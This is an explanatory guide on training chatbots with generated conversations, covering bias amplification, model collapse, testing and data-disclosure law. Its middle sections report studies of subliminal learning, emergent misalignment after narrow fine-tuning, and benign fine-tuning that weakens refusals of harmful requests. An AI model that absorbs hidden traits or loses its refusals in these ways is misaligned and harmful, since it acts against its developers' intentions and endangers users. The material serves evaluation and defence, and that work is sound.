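After ten rounds, the error is 10*c* if each new batch replaces the earlier data and about 1.55*c* if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the batch from round *n* makes up only 1/*n* of the dataset. The proof uses squared error, so that batch's noise adds *c*/*n*² to the total instead of *c*.

Rare details can still disappear. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Generated dialogue could likewise have speakers balanced by gender but lose those with a less common trait.

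### When feedback stays stable

Accumulation limits random errors, but a bias shifts the data in the same direction each time. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when such a bias stays within bounds. In their example, two-thirds of the women in a set of pictures of health workers are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing visible distinguishes them. A program that always picks the more likely label will label every picture "nurse", leaving the next program no examples of female doctors. A text generator that always writes the most likely word makes the same kind of choice. A program that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time will mislabel many pictures but keep the overall proportions.

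The theorem covers a dataset that grows in every round by *m* human examples and *k* model-labelled ones. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can differ in bias from the data it trained on. If δ does not grow as the dataset gets larger, the bias of the model's output never moves further from the human level than

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

If δ is 2 points, the limit is 4 points when half of the new examples are human and 10 points when only a fifth are, no matter how many rounds follow.

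The experimental results mostly matched the theory's predictions. In one experiment, half the pictures were of dogs, and an image classifier predicted dogs at close to that rate. After 90 rounds in which 80% of the new labels came from the model, the share of dogs in its predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier also became more accurate overall as the dataset grew, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed this shift.

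In another experiment, a model labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with more men than women, the model increasingly labelled people as men. New human labels did little to reduce the bias because the first model's error was so large.

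Taori and Hashimoto also used GPT-2 to complete sentences, many of them toxic, and fine-tuned the next model on a mix in which 80% of the new completions were model-generated. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the likelier options, with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. After 13 rounds, the share of toxic completions was still 14.5% with sampling, but beam search had lowered it to 11.5%. Since 23% of the human completions were toxic, beam search had moved the model further from its data, though most developers would welcome the lower toxicity.

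Repetition was a greater problem. The researchers counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the theoretical limit.

A team that wants stable proportions should therefore generate with ordinary random sampling. Keeping only the best-scoring conversation from each group of candidates, as Synthetic-Persona-Chat's critic does, could undo some of the benefit, because the kept conversations are no longer a random sample of what the model writes. The theorem also assumes that the inputs always come from the same human source, which fits a project that keeps real users' messages and generates only the replies. If a model also writes the users' messages, both sides can drift and the guarantee no longer applies.

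### A toy model of growing bias

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much the choice of data matters. As in the earlier example, 70% of the nurses in the human conversations are women. Each student learns the share of women among nurses in its training mix exactly, but the conversations it generates have a share 4 percentage points higher. The first student trains only on human data. The table shows how many percentage points the share in the training mix rises under three policies.

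| Round | Generated data replaces everything | Equal batches accumulate on the human data | Half of every mix is fresh human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

After five rounds of replacement, 90% of the nurses in the training data are women, compared with 75.8% under accumulation and 73.9% with fresh human data.

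Accumulation slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Round *n* adds 4/(*n* + 1) points, and the sum of these additions has no upper limit. After 100 rounds, the total rise would be 16.8 points. This is consistent with the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which is about random errors. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas shifts that are always in the same direction add up.

With fresh human data in every round, the bias does level off. Let *g* be the generated share, *d* the push and *b* the rise in the training mix. At the limit, a new round leaves *b* unchanged, so *b* = *g*(*b* + *d*), which gives

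*b* = *gd* / (1 − *g*).

With a push of 4 points, the limit is 4 points when half the mix is generated and 16 points when 80% is. At 90%, the formula gives 36 points, which is impossible because a rise from 70% to 100% is only 30 points. A real push would have to shrink before then. The generator's own output is *d* points above the mix, so its limit is *d*/(1 − *g*), which is Taori and Hashimoto's limit in different symbols.

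A team can turn the formula round to find the largest generated share that keeps the rise below a chosen limit *L*:

*g* = *L* / (*L* + *d*).

With a push of 4 points, the rise stays under 2 points only if generated conversations make up no more than a third of each mix. The team can estimate the push by comparing the generated batch with the mix that the generator trained on. A team could easily overlook the drift in a single round, because detecting a change from 70% to 74% takes nearly 2,000 conversations with nurses from each source, according to the sample-size formula for audits.

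Mislabelled logs make the true generated share higher than it looks. If 40% of the "fresh human" half is model output with the same bias, *g* is 0.7 rather than 0.5, and the limit rises from 4 points to 9.3. Accumulating data also helps less when the generated batches are large. If the team with 10,000 human chats added 990,000 generated ones in every round, the rise after five rounds would be 9.1 points, even though the team had kept every human chat.

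Real biases may not follow this pattern. The effect may vary with the data, the model and the group. In the biography experiments by Li and colleagues, some gaps widened even with fresh human data.

### Political bias over ten rounds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked the political slant of GPT-2 over ten rounds. They first fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from outlets rated left, centre and right. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, using the same deterministic method every time, and they trained the next model on the output. A separate classifier labelled each generated article as left, centre or right.

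Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of the model's articles leaned right. This rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round. In one example, the generated versions always described immigrants as "illegal", where the original article used "undocumented". The writing also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth round.

Keeping human articles helped with both problems. When the researchers added a random 10% of these to each round, 41.9% of the final articles leaned right. When they kept all the data from earlier rounds, 42.7% did. Both shares are lower than before the first generated round, though still above a third.

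Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. They offer three pieces of evidence.

The researchers first ran a statistical simulation with 100,000 samples per round, enough to make sampling error negligible. The estimates still drifted towards the distribution of the original, biased data, which shows that bias can grow without collapse in a toy model. But the researchers designed the simulation to produce this drift by giving more weight to samples that the biased model favoured, so it doesn't establish that language models behave this way.

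They also started a new series with articles from centre-rated outlets only. Keeping 10% of the human articles preserved the quality of the writing, but the share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The researchers count this as amplification, but the models may simply have been getting closer to their training data, since it all came from centre-rated outlets.

In the third comparison, of 9,216 neurons in the models, 3,243 had weight changes that correlated with changes in political slant, and 1,033 had weight changes that correlated with changes in quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This is consistent with the changes in slant and quality having separate causes. But a correlation doesn't show that a neuron produces the slant, and with a 5% threshold, about 460 of the 9,216 neurons would pass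 each test by chance.

Bias and declining writing quality may each occur without the other, so a team should measure bias in every round even if the writing stays good.

### Fairness collapse

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, make the stronger claim that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions.

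Their main measure is the equal opportunity gap. For each profession, they calculate how often the model correctly recognises men in that job and subtract how often it recognises women. If it recognises 90% of male architects and 80% of female ones, the gap for architects is 10 points. To combine the gaps across professions, they square them, average the squares and take the square root, so a disadvantage for women in one job doesn't cancel out a disadvantage for men in another. Gaps of 10 and −20, for example, combine to 15.8.

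The researchers trained the first model on the human biographies. In the main experiment, they gave it the first 30 tokens of each biography and had it write the rest, so about half of the text was generated. They trained the same model further on the results and repeated the process for five rounds. In a few-shot version, they gave the model three human biographies as examples and had it write a complete new one. They tested every model on human biographies kept out of training, where it had to choose between the correct profession and a related one.

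In the main experiment, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. The model started out 9 points worse at recognizing male nurses than female nurses and ended 43 points worse. For attorneys, it started out 21 points worse at recognizing women than men and ended 49 points worse.

The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model had not degraded, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. Generated text tends to become more predictable, so perplexity can improve while the model gets worse. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.14% to 32.08%, a serious loss of ability. Wang and colleagues also saw GPT-2's perplexity improve even as its articles turned into nonsense.

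The appendix has a more informative control experiment, in which the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies. Its first round is the starting point for the other experiments, so it has four further rounds instead of five.

| Further rounds | Gap, completed biographies | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human only | MMLU, completed biographies | MMLU, few-shot | MMLU, human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
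| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 42.14 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 41.97 | 40.55 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.54 | 38.80 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.54 | 29.23 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.82 | 26.85 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.08 | 24.63 | – |

Training on human biographies lowered the MMLU score almost as much as training on model-completed ones, and improved perplexity from 16.07 to 12.01. Much of the lost ability therefore seems to come from repeatedly training a small model on biographies. But with human data the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so the generated text probably caused the gap to grow in the other runs.

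In the few-shot version, the gap rose to 18.82 and then returned nearly to where it started, but the model had not recovered. Its final MMLU score of 24.63% was no better than guessing among four options, and its accuracy at naming professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that performs badly for every group can have a small gap between groups, so a team should look at each group's results as well as the difference.

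The best support for the claim comes from a version in which every round started from the same earlier model instead of the latest one. After one round of completed biographies, the gap had reached 17.51 while the MMLU score was unchanged at 42.16, so bias appeared before any loss of ability. But after five rounds the gap was 17.92. Nearly all of the increase came from the first round, with little sign of a steady build-up.

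The results for single professions also vary widely between rounds. In that same version, the gap for nurses went from 27 points to 15, 8, 49 and then 12, so a difference of a point or two between rounds means little. Proskurina and colleagues also discarded the earlier generated data in each round and included no complete human biographies in the training data, so they did not test accumulating data as a remedy. It remains open whether a much larger model trained on dialogue would behave the same way.

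In the comparison, restarting from the original pretrained model in each round, rather than training the latest student model further, limited the loss of ability. A chatbot team can take the same precaution. With completed biographies, the final MMLU score was 39.14% with restarting and 32.08% without.

### When bias falls or settles

*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about neural collapse, a geometric pattern that can appear inside a network late in training. In a language model, it means that the internal representation of a context lines up closely with the stored vector for the word that comes next. The researchers found closer alignment for gender-related words in versions of the model BERT that others had already made less biased. Training models to increase this alignment made them fairer. The researchers trained nothing on repeated rounds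 of model output, and neural collapse doesn't involve losing rare content, so their result doesn't contradict those above and gives no reason to think that model collapse makes a chatbot fairer.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) provide more relevant counter-evidence in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, about 50 short instructions, such as one to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had it write five new ones from each. They fed the results back in for two more rounds, ending with 6,250 instructions. They did not retrain the model between rounds, so the process resembles ConvoGen's iterative sampling more than repeated training.

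The researchers started with low, medium and high levels of gender bias. They measured the share of texts whose meaning was much closer to typically male examples than to typically female ones, or the reverse. They also measured the share of texts mentioning gender that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

| Starting bias | By meaning, start | By meaning, round 3 | By pronoun, start | By pronoun, round 3 |
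|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.0% | 10.9% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| Medium | 18.0% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| High | 27.3% | 20.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |

When bias was measured by meaning, it rose in texts that started with low bias and fell in texts that started with high bias. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model pulls text towards its own natural level of bias, about 11% to 13%. But when bias was measured by pronouns, it rose in texts that started with low or medium bias and hardly changed in those that started with high bias. Even by meaning, the texts that started with high bias were still well above the supposed natural level after three rounds. The starting figures also come from very few texts.

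If a generator has a natural level of bias, cleaning the seeds will help only for a while, because later rounds will drift back to that level. The team would have to change what the generator writes. Kattamuri and colleagues tried adding an opposite version of each gendered instruction, such as one about a male nurse to match one about a female nurse. To score bias, they trained a simple classifier to guess whether a text was associated with men or women and measured the gap between its two probabilities. Adding the opposite versions lowered the average score from 0.207 to 0.018. Deleting the most stereotyped instructions instead lowered the average only to 0.192, and doubled the score for the medium starting level of bias.

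Adding opposite versions takes little effort, and a dialogue team could do it in every round. But the texts with opposite versions scored worse on the measure of meaning, and the classifier's score does not directly measure how a chatbot trained on them would treat its users.

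## Testing the trained chatbot and documenting its data

A dataset can pass every filter and still produce a bad chatbot. The chatbot may learn something that no reader could find in the conversations, or lose some of its earlier safety training. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. A team therefore has to test the chatbot itself. It also needs a record of how it made the data, so that it can trace a fault to its source.

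### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its generator's preferences from text that has nothing to do with them, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. It has six steps:

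1. Give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through instructions or fine-tuning. This model is the generator.
2. Have the generator write something unrelated, such as number sequences or code.
3. Delete any text that refers to the trait, even subtly.
4. Take a copy of the original model, without the trait, and fine-tune it on the remaining text. This is the student.
5. Fine-tune a control in the same way, on text from the model without the trait.
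6. Ask both a neutral question, such as what their favourite animal is.

For each trait, the researchers used 10,000 texts, each continuing a given sequence with up to ten more numbers. In one test with a Qwen model, the generator was instructed to favour Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell number sequences written with a trait from those written without one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The numbers contained almost no detectable sign of the trait, so a content filter would have had nothing to remove.

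The effect varied by trait, type of data and model. Students trained on numbers from generators with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals, and chess moves carried traits more weakly than numbers. A Gemma model showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Training also changed how the students answered. The control gave a proper one-word answer about animals 99% of the time, while the Qwen students did so about half the time. Students trained for a favourite politician became less likely to decline the question.

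Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced much of this unevenness to the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's own weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables whose product has the same shape, with

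*r* × (4,000 + 4,000)

numbers between them, where *r* is the rank. At rank 8 that is 64,000.

When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, the student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32. The rate was only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. The rank 32 student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

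Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. That is reassuring for teams that train every weight, but many small teams use LoRA because it costs less. The original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't explain how its fine-tuning service works. For testing, the result about system prompts matters most, because a team that tests its chatbot without the system prompt it will use for customers could miss a trait that customers would see.

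### Choosing a generator from another family

The generator and student in these experiments started as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports results for OLMo and Qwen models trained on each other's numbers. The table shows how often each student named the animal its generator favored.

| Animal | Qwen, before | Qwen, after OLMo's numbers | OLMo, before | OLMo, after Qwen's numbers |
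|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The largest rise was 1.3 points, and four of the six rates fell. Three animals and two models are a small sample, but generating conversations with a model from a different family than the student's is an easy precaution. A model's brand name doesn't reliably identify its family. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 model, for example, is a fine-tuned Qwen.

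A team that has its chatbot write the training data for the next version can't follow this advice to change model families, because both versions usually start from the same base model. Subliminal learning is therefore most likely when a team repeats this process over several rounds. Changing families also doesn't stop a student model from learning patterns that are visible in the text. If the generated conversations make most nurses female, the student will learn that skew whichever family the generator belongs to.

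Later experiments found broader forms of the effect that are harder to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits rise along with the intended one, so a generator that favours emerald may also push its student towards similar colours. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned skills this way, and one student's score at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes traits passing to a student through a judge model's scores, though only for some pairs of traits. A team that rewards its chatbot with such scores has reason to record which model gave them.

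Researchers had planted most of these traits on purpose, and the text that carried them was mostly numbers. It is uncertain how often a generator's accidental prejudice would pass through everyday conversation in the same hidden way. A simple check is to ask the student and a control the same neutral questions about favourite people, places, religions and brands many times and compare the answers. Nief and colleagues used 50 wordings of their question and collected 100 answers to each.

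### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's general behaviour after training on narrow data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they fine-tuned a model on code with security holes, and it then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Other researchers got the same effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

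These datasets are closer to dialogue than insecure code is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. None of the model's test answers were misaligned before fine-tuning on risky financial data, but 40.7% were afterwards. Its score on a test of honesty also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A knowledgeable reader could find the fault in this data, unlike in subliminal learning, where it is invisible. But most harm filters are built to detect things like insults, threats and sexual content, and a generated conversation in which a friendly assistant tells a pensioner to put all their savings into one company's shares contains none of these. A team that generates advice on health, money or law needs someone who knows the subject to check whether the advice is right. The researchers trained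 on data chosen for its bad advice, so it is unclear from these results how much effect a handful of bad answers would have in a large, mostly sound dataset.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven, because some test questions bring out far more of it than others. Testing with only a short list of questions can therefore give misleading results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly notes that two models can have the same overall rate of misaligned answers on the questions researchers have mostly used since 2025 and still misbehave in different ways.

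That paper introduces EMERGE, a benchmark with three features that a chatbot team can borrow. It compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data and tests models on subjects outside the training data. It also measures general ability, because a model that has become incoherent can give alarming answers without any change in its aims.

### How harmless conversations weaken refusals

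Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can partly undo this training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) starts with models whose rate is close to zero and studies how it rises after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and no refusals.

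*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares datasets by how much more often chat models carry out harmful requests after fine-tuning on them. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with LoRA, three times on each dataset.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned models with clearly weaker refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
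| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, and people wrote those in Dolly. The median damage was the same for both, so the loss of refusals isn't specific to generated text. Both datasets train the model to do what the user asks, and nearly all their examples are requests it should carry out.

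Narrower data did less harm. In models trained on a single kind of task, harmful compliance mostly stayed within a few points of its starting level. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses from GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a team can't assume that a dataset is safe to train on because its content is harmless. Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA, and the resulting models carried out between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests. A team that switches to full fine-tuning to avoid subliminal learning may therefore end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

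Role-play is a particular concern for dialogue because so many generated conversations begin with a persona. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 95 roles, which raised the average role-play score from 19.62 to 27.32 but reduced safety. A model trained to always stay in character may be less likely to break off and refuse.

Filtering is a poor defence here. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples but miss the harmless ones that weaken safety. However, a damaged model still seems to recognise harmful requests. In the experiments with the seven chat models, a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activity, even after its refusals had weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* likewise attributes the damage to the link between recognising a request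 and refusing it, and argues that this also explains why safety is recoverable.

If so, a modest number of good examples may be enough to repair the link. The conversations a careful filter keeps because they answer dangerous subjects well could clearly serve as those examples. A team should still measure the result, since none of these findings shows how many examples a dialogue dataset would need.

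### Three models to compare

The main comparison is between the student and a control trained on the human conversations alone, but a team also needs to test the model it started from. Suppose the starting model answers 2% of harmful requests, the control 15% and the student 16%. Almost all of the increase then comes from fine-tuning itself, and deleting the generated conversations would hardly help. If the control instead answers 3%, the generated conversations are the likely cause of the student's higher rate.

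The control and the student should start from the same model and train with the same settings for the same length of time. Each also needs several training runs. In the experiments with the seven chat models, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, between runs that differed only in their random seed.

All three models should get the finished product's system prompt and chat format. Repeating part of the test without the system prompt is also worthwhile, because some customers will find ways around it.

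The test requests should come from people and include situations that nobody asked the generator to write. The people who grade the replies shouldn't know which model wrote them. If a language model does most of the grading, it should belong to a different family from both the generator and the student, and people should check a sample of its grades for every group and topic.

### Paired prompts

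A paired prompt is a request in two or more versions that differ only in who seems to be asking. The team might change the name at the end of a message, mention that the user is deaf, or rewrite the question in another dialect. It then compares the accuracy, length and tone of the replies.

Some differences in the chatbot's answers are appropriate. For example, a wheelchair user who asks for a route to the station should get one without stairs. Before running the test, the team should therefore sort its requests by whether the detail about the user should change the answer. Using several names per group is better than using one, since a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. When the test varies dialect, someone who speaks the dialect should confirm that both versions of a request ask for the same thing.

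Suppose a team is building a chatbot that gives housing advice in Britain. The team writes 400 requests and makes four versions of each, signed with a name common in English, Polish, Nigerian or Pakistani families. Reviewers grade each reply as good or not, with the names hidden.

| Names | Good replies, control | Good replies, student | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 288 (72%) | 320 (80%) | +8 |
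| Polish | 284 (71%) | 316 (79%) | +8 |
| Nigerian | 288 (72%) | 320 (80%) | +8 |
| Pakistani | 284 (71%) | 260 (65%) | −6 |
| All | 1,144 (71.5%) | 1,216 (76%) | +4.5 |

Users with Pakistani names get worse advice from the student than from the control, and they are now 15 points behind users with English names instead of 1. A team that looked only at the bottom row would still release the student, because the average has improved by 4.5 points.

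The fall would be even harder to see in ordinary use. If 3% of the chatbot's users had Pakistani names and all other users gained 8 points, the average across users would rise by 7.6 points.

The team should check that the fall isn't chance, using the same calculation as in the swap test on the generator. Only requests where the grade changed count. Suppose that for Pakistani names, 50 replies went from good to bad and 26 from bad to good. The test statistic is

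(26 − 50) / √(26 + 50) ≈ −2.75.

Because the team has tested four groups, the threshold should rise from the usual 1.96 to about 2.50, which the result also passes. This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of requests but not in training, so the team still has to see the same fall in its other training runs.

Next, the team should read the 50 replies that got worse and look for the cause in the generated conversations. Perhaps the generator had users with Pakistani names ask about visas whatever the topic, and the student learned to bring up immigration when somebody asks about a broken boiler. The team could then regenerate those conversations without the names and retrain the student. It should test the retrained student on new requests.

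### Long conversations

Testing a chatbot with single questions is easy but misses many of the problems that arise in dialogue. A chatbot may refuse a request at first but comply the fourth time, stop adjusting its answers for a fifteen-year-old user, or become ruder as the user does.

The most controlled method is to cut off the transcript of a human conversation at a chosen point and have each model write the next reply. Cutting the same transcript after two, ten and twenty turns shows whether the replies get worse as the conversation gets longer. But the model didn't write the earlier replies in the transcript, so the test can't show problems that build up gradually from its own replies.

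This part of the testing requires live conversations with people. The team can give each tester a goal and a way of behaving, such as playing an angry customer who leaves out half the facts, and have them talk to both models in random order. Simulated users are cheaper and can find gross failures, but they are too polite and forthcoming to replace people in the final test. Testers should include members of the groups the chatbot will serve, writing as they normally do.

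Graders should read whole conversations and mark the turn where the first serious fault occurs. This can distinguish two models with the same overall score when one tends to fail immediately and the other only after a long argument.

### Sexual topics, self-harm and refusing too much

Tests on sensitive subjects need at least two scores, because a chatbot can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. If the test contained only harmful requests, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless.

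For sexual topics, the team should write both requests that its policy forbids and harmless questions, such as a teenager asking about contraception or a cancer patient asking about sex after treatment. It should also write pairs of questions that differ only in who is asking. If the chatbot answers a question about safe sex from a straight couple but refuses the same question from a gay couple, the harm filter may have removed too many conversations about gay people from the training data. For a romance chatbot, where some sexual content is allowed, the test should include conversations in which the user says partway through that they are under age.

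Replies about self-harm need finer grades than "safe" and "unsafe". A reply that encourages suicide is the worst failure, but a flat refusal to discuss the subject can also hurt someone who has just confided in the chatbot. Clinicians should write the standard and grade the replies. Good tests include an open statement of suicidal intent, an indirect sign such as giving away a beloved pet, and a conversation in which the user mentions wanting to die only after twenty turns about work. The same message should appear in standard English, in dialect and with the spelling mistakes of someone typing in distress.

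To measure over-refusal, the team needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a frozen computer program, how much of a painkiller is safe for a child, or what a crime novelist should know about poisons. The team should compare these results with those from the list of harmful requests, because a new version that refuses more of both may only have become more likely to refuse in general.

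Before the team sees any results, it should write down which ones would stop the release, such as a drop of more than three points for any group or a single reply that encourages suicide. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### The dataset record

When a test fails, a team can look for the cause only if it knows how it made the conversations. Memory and saved files aren't enough, because a company can change or withdraw a hosted model while a project is still using it. For example, Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the main subliminal learning experiments on the original models because OpenAI no longer offered fine-tuning for them.

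The table shows what a record might contain for the insurer that adds generated injury claims to 5,000 customer chats. The details are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Exact model version, dates of use, randomness setting; a different family from the student |
| Prompts | Full text of every version, including instructions deleted before training |
| Seeds | 40 accident types listed by claims handlers; no customer data |
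| Drafts | 200 conversations |
| Duplicate check | Removed 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Harm filter | Policy version 2, threshold 0.7; removed 12 of 197 (6.1%), of which 9 were harmless descriptions of serious injuries |
| Human review | Handlers edited every draft and rejected 25 of 185 (13.5%) |
| Generated share | 160 of 5,160 conversations (3.1%); 6.7% of words |
| Known gaps | Few serious injuries; almost no customers over 75; English only |
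| Tests | Results for the starting model, control and student, by group and topic |

Reading the entries together can help explain problems with the chatbot. For example, the filter wrongly removed nine conversations about serious injuries, so the dataset has few of them. If someone later complained that the chatbot is clumsy with badly hurt customers, this gap would be the first likely cause to check. The record should also give removal rates for each group that has enough conversations to calculate them.

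Teams often tell a generator to play a persona or follow a rule, then delete that instruction from the finished conversations. The deleted instruction is easy to forget, but it shaped every line, and subliminal learning suggests that its influence could go beyond what a reader can see.

The team should label each conversation with its generator, prompt and seed so that it can remove a bad batch and retrain. It should also keep rejected conversations in a separate, restricted store so that it can check later whether a filter was too strict. Illegal material is an exception, since the team may have no right to keep it.

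### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China all have rules on training data, and each treats synthetic data differently.

| Rule | Who it covers | Duty concerning synthetic data | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU template for training summaries | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Publish whether they used it, in what form, and which models made it | August 2025 |
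| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that the public in California can use | Publish whether they used it; the purpose is optional | January 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like chatbots | Providers of emotionally interactive chatbots to the public in China | Assess its safety | July 2026 |

None of these provisions obliges a developer to publish the generated share or the chatbot's results for different groups.

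The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form. Section 2.5 covers text that a provider made, or had made for it, to train directly on another model's output. If the other model is on the market, the provider must name it and link to its summary, if there is one. If the model isn't on the market, such as the provider's own unreleased model, the provider must describe it, including its training data in general terms if the provider knows what that was and people need the information to exercise their rights.

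A dataset's source determines where it is reported in the form. A provider that trained on a free public collection of generated conversations, such as SODA, reports it with the other public datasets. Using a model to clean or enrich data, for example by adding automatic labels or image descriptions, doesn't make the data synthetic. Rewriting users' messages, as PersonaFactory does, is harder to classify, although newly generated replies clearly belong in section 2.5. The Commission states that providers needn't disclose the exact mix of their data, but they do have to describe in general terms how they removed illegal content.

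Many chatbot teams fine-tune somebody else's model, and they must publish the summary only if their changes are large enough to make them the provider of a new general-purpose model. The summary then covers only the data they added and names the model they modified. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

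*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. A small company that turns an open model into a companion chatbot is therefore likely to be covered, whether or not it charges for the service. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

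The developer has to post documentation on its website before each release. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code lists twelve items, including the sources of the datasets, roughly how many data points they have, whether they contain personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. The twelfth is whether the developer used "synthetic data generation", which the statute defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Conversations modelled on human examples fit this definition well. Those that a model wrote from a one-line topic fit it less clearly, but disclosing them takes only a sentence. The developer doesn't have to name the model that generated the conversations.

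The AI company xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to block it. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI argued its appeal on 18 November and that the court had published no decision ten days later. Developers have to comply until the court rules.

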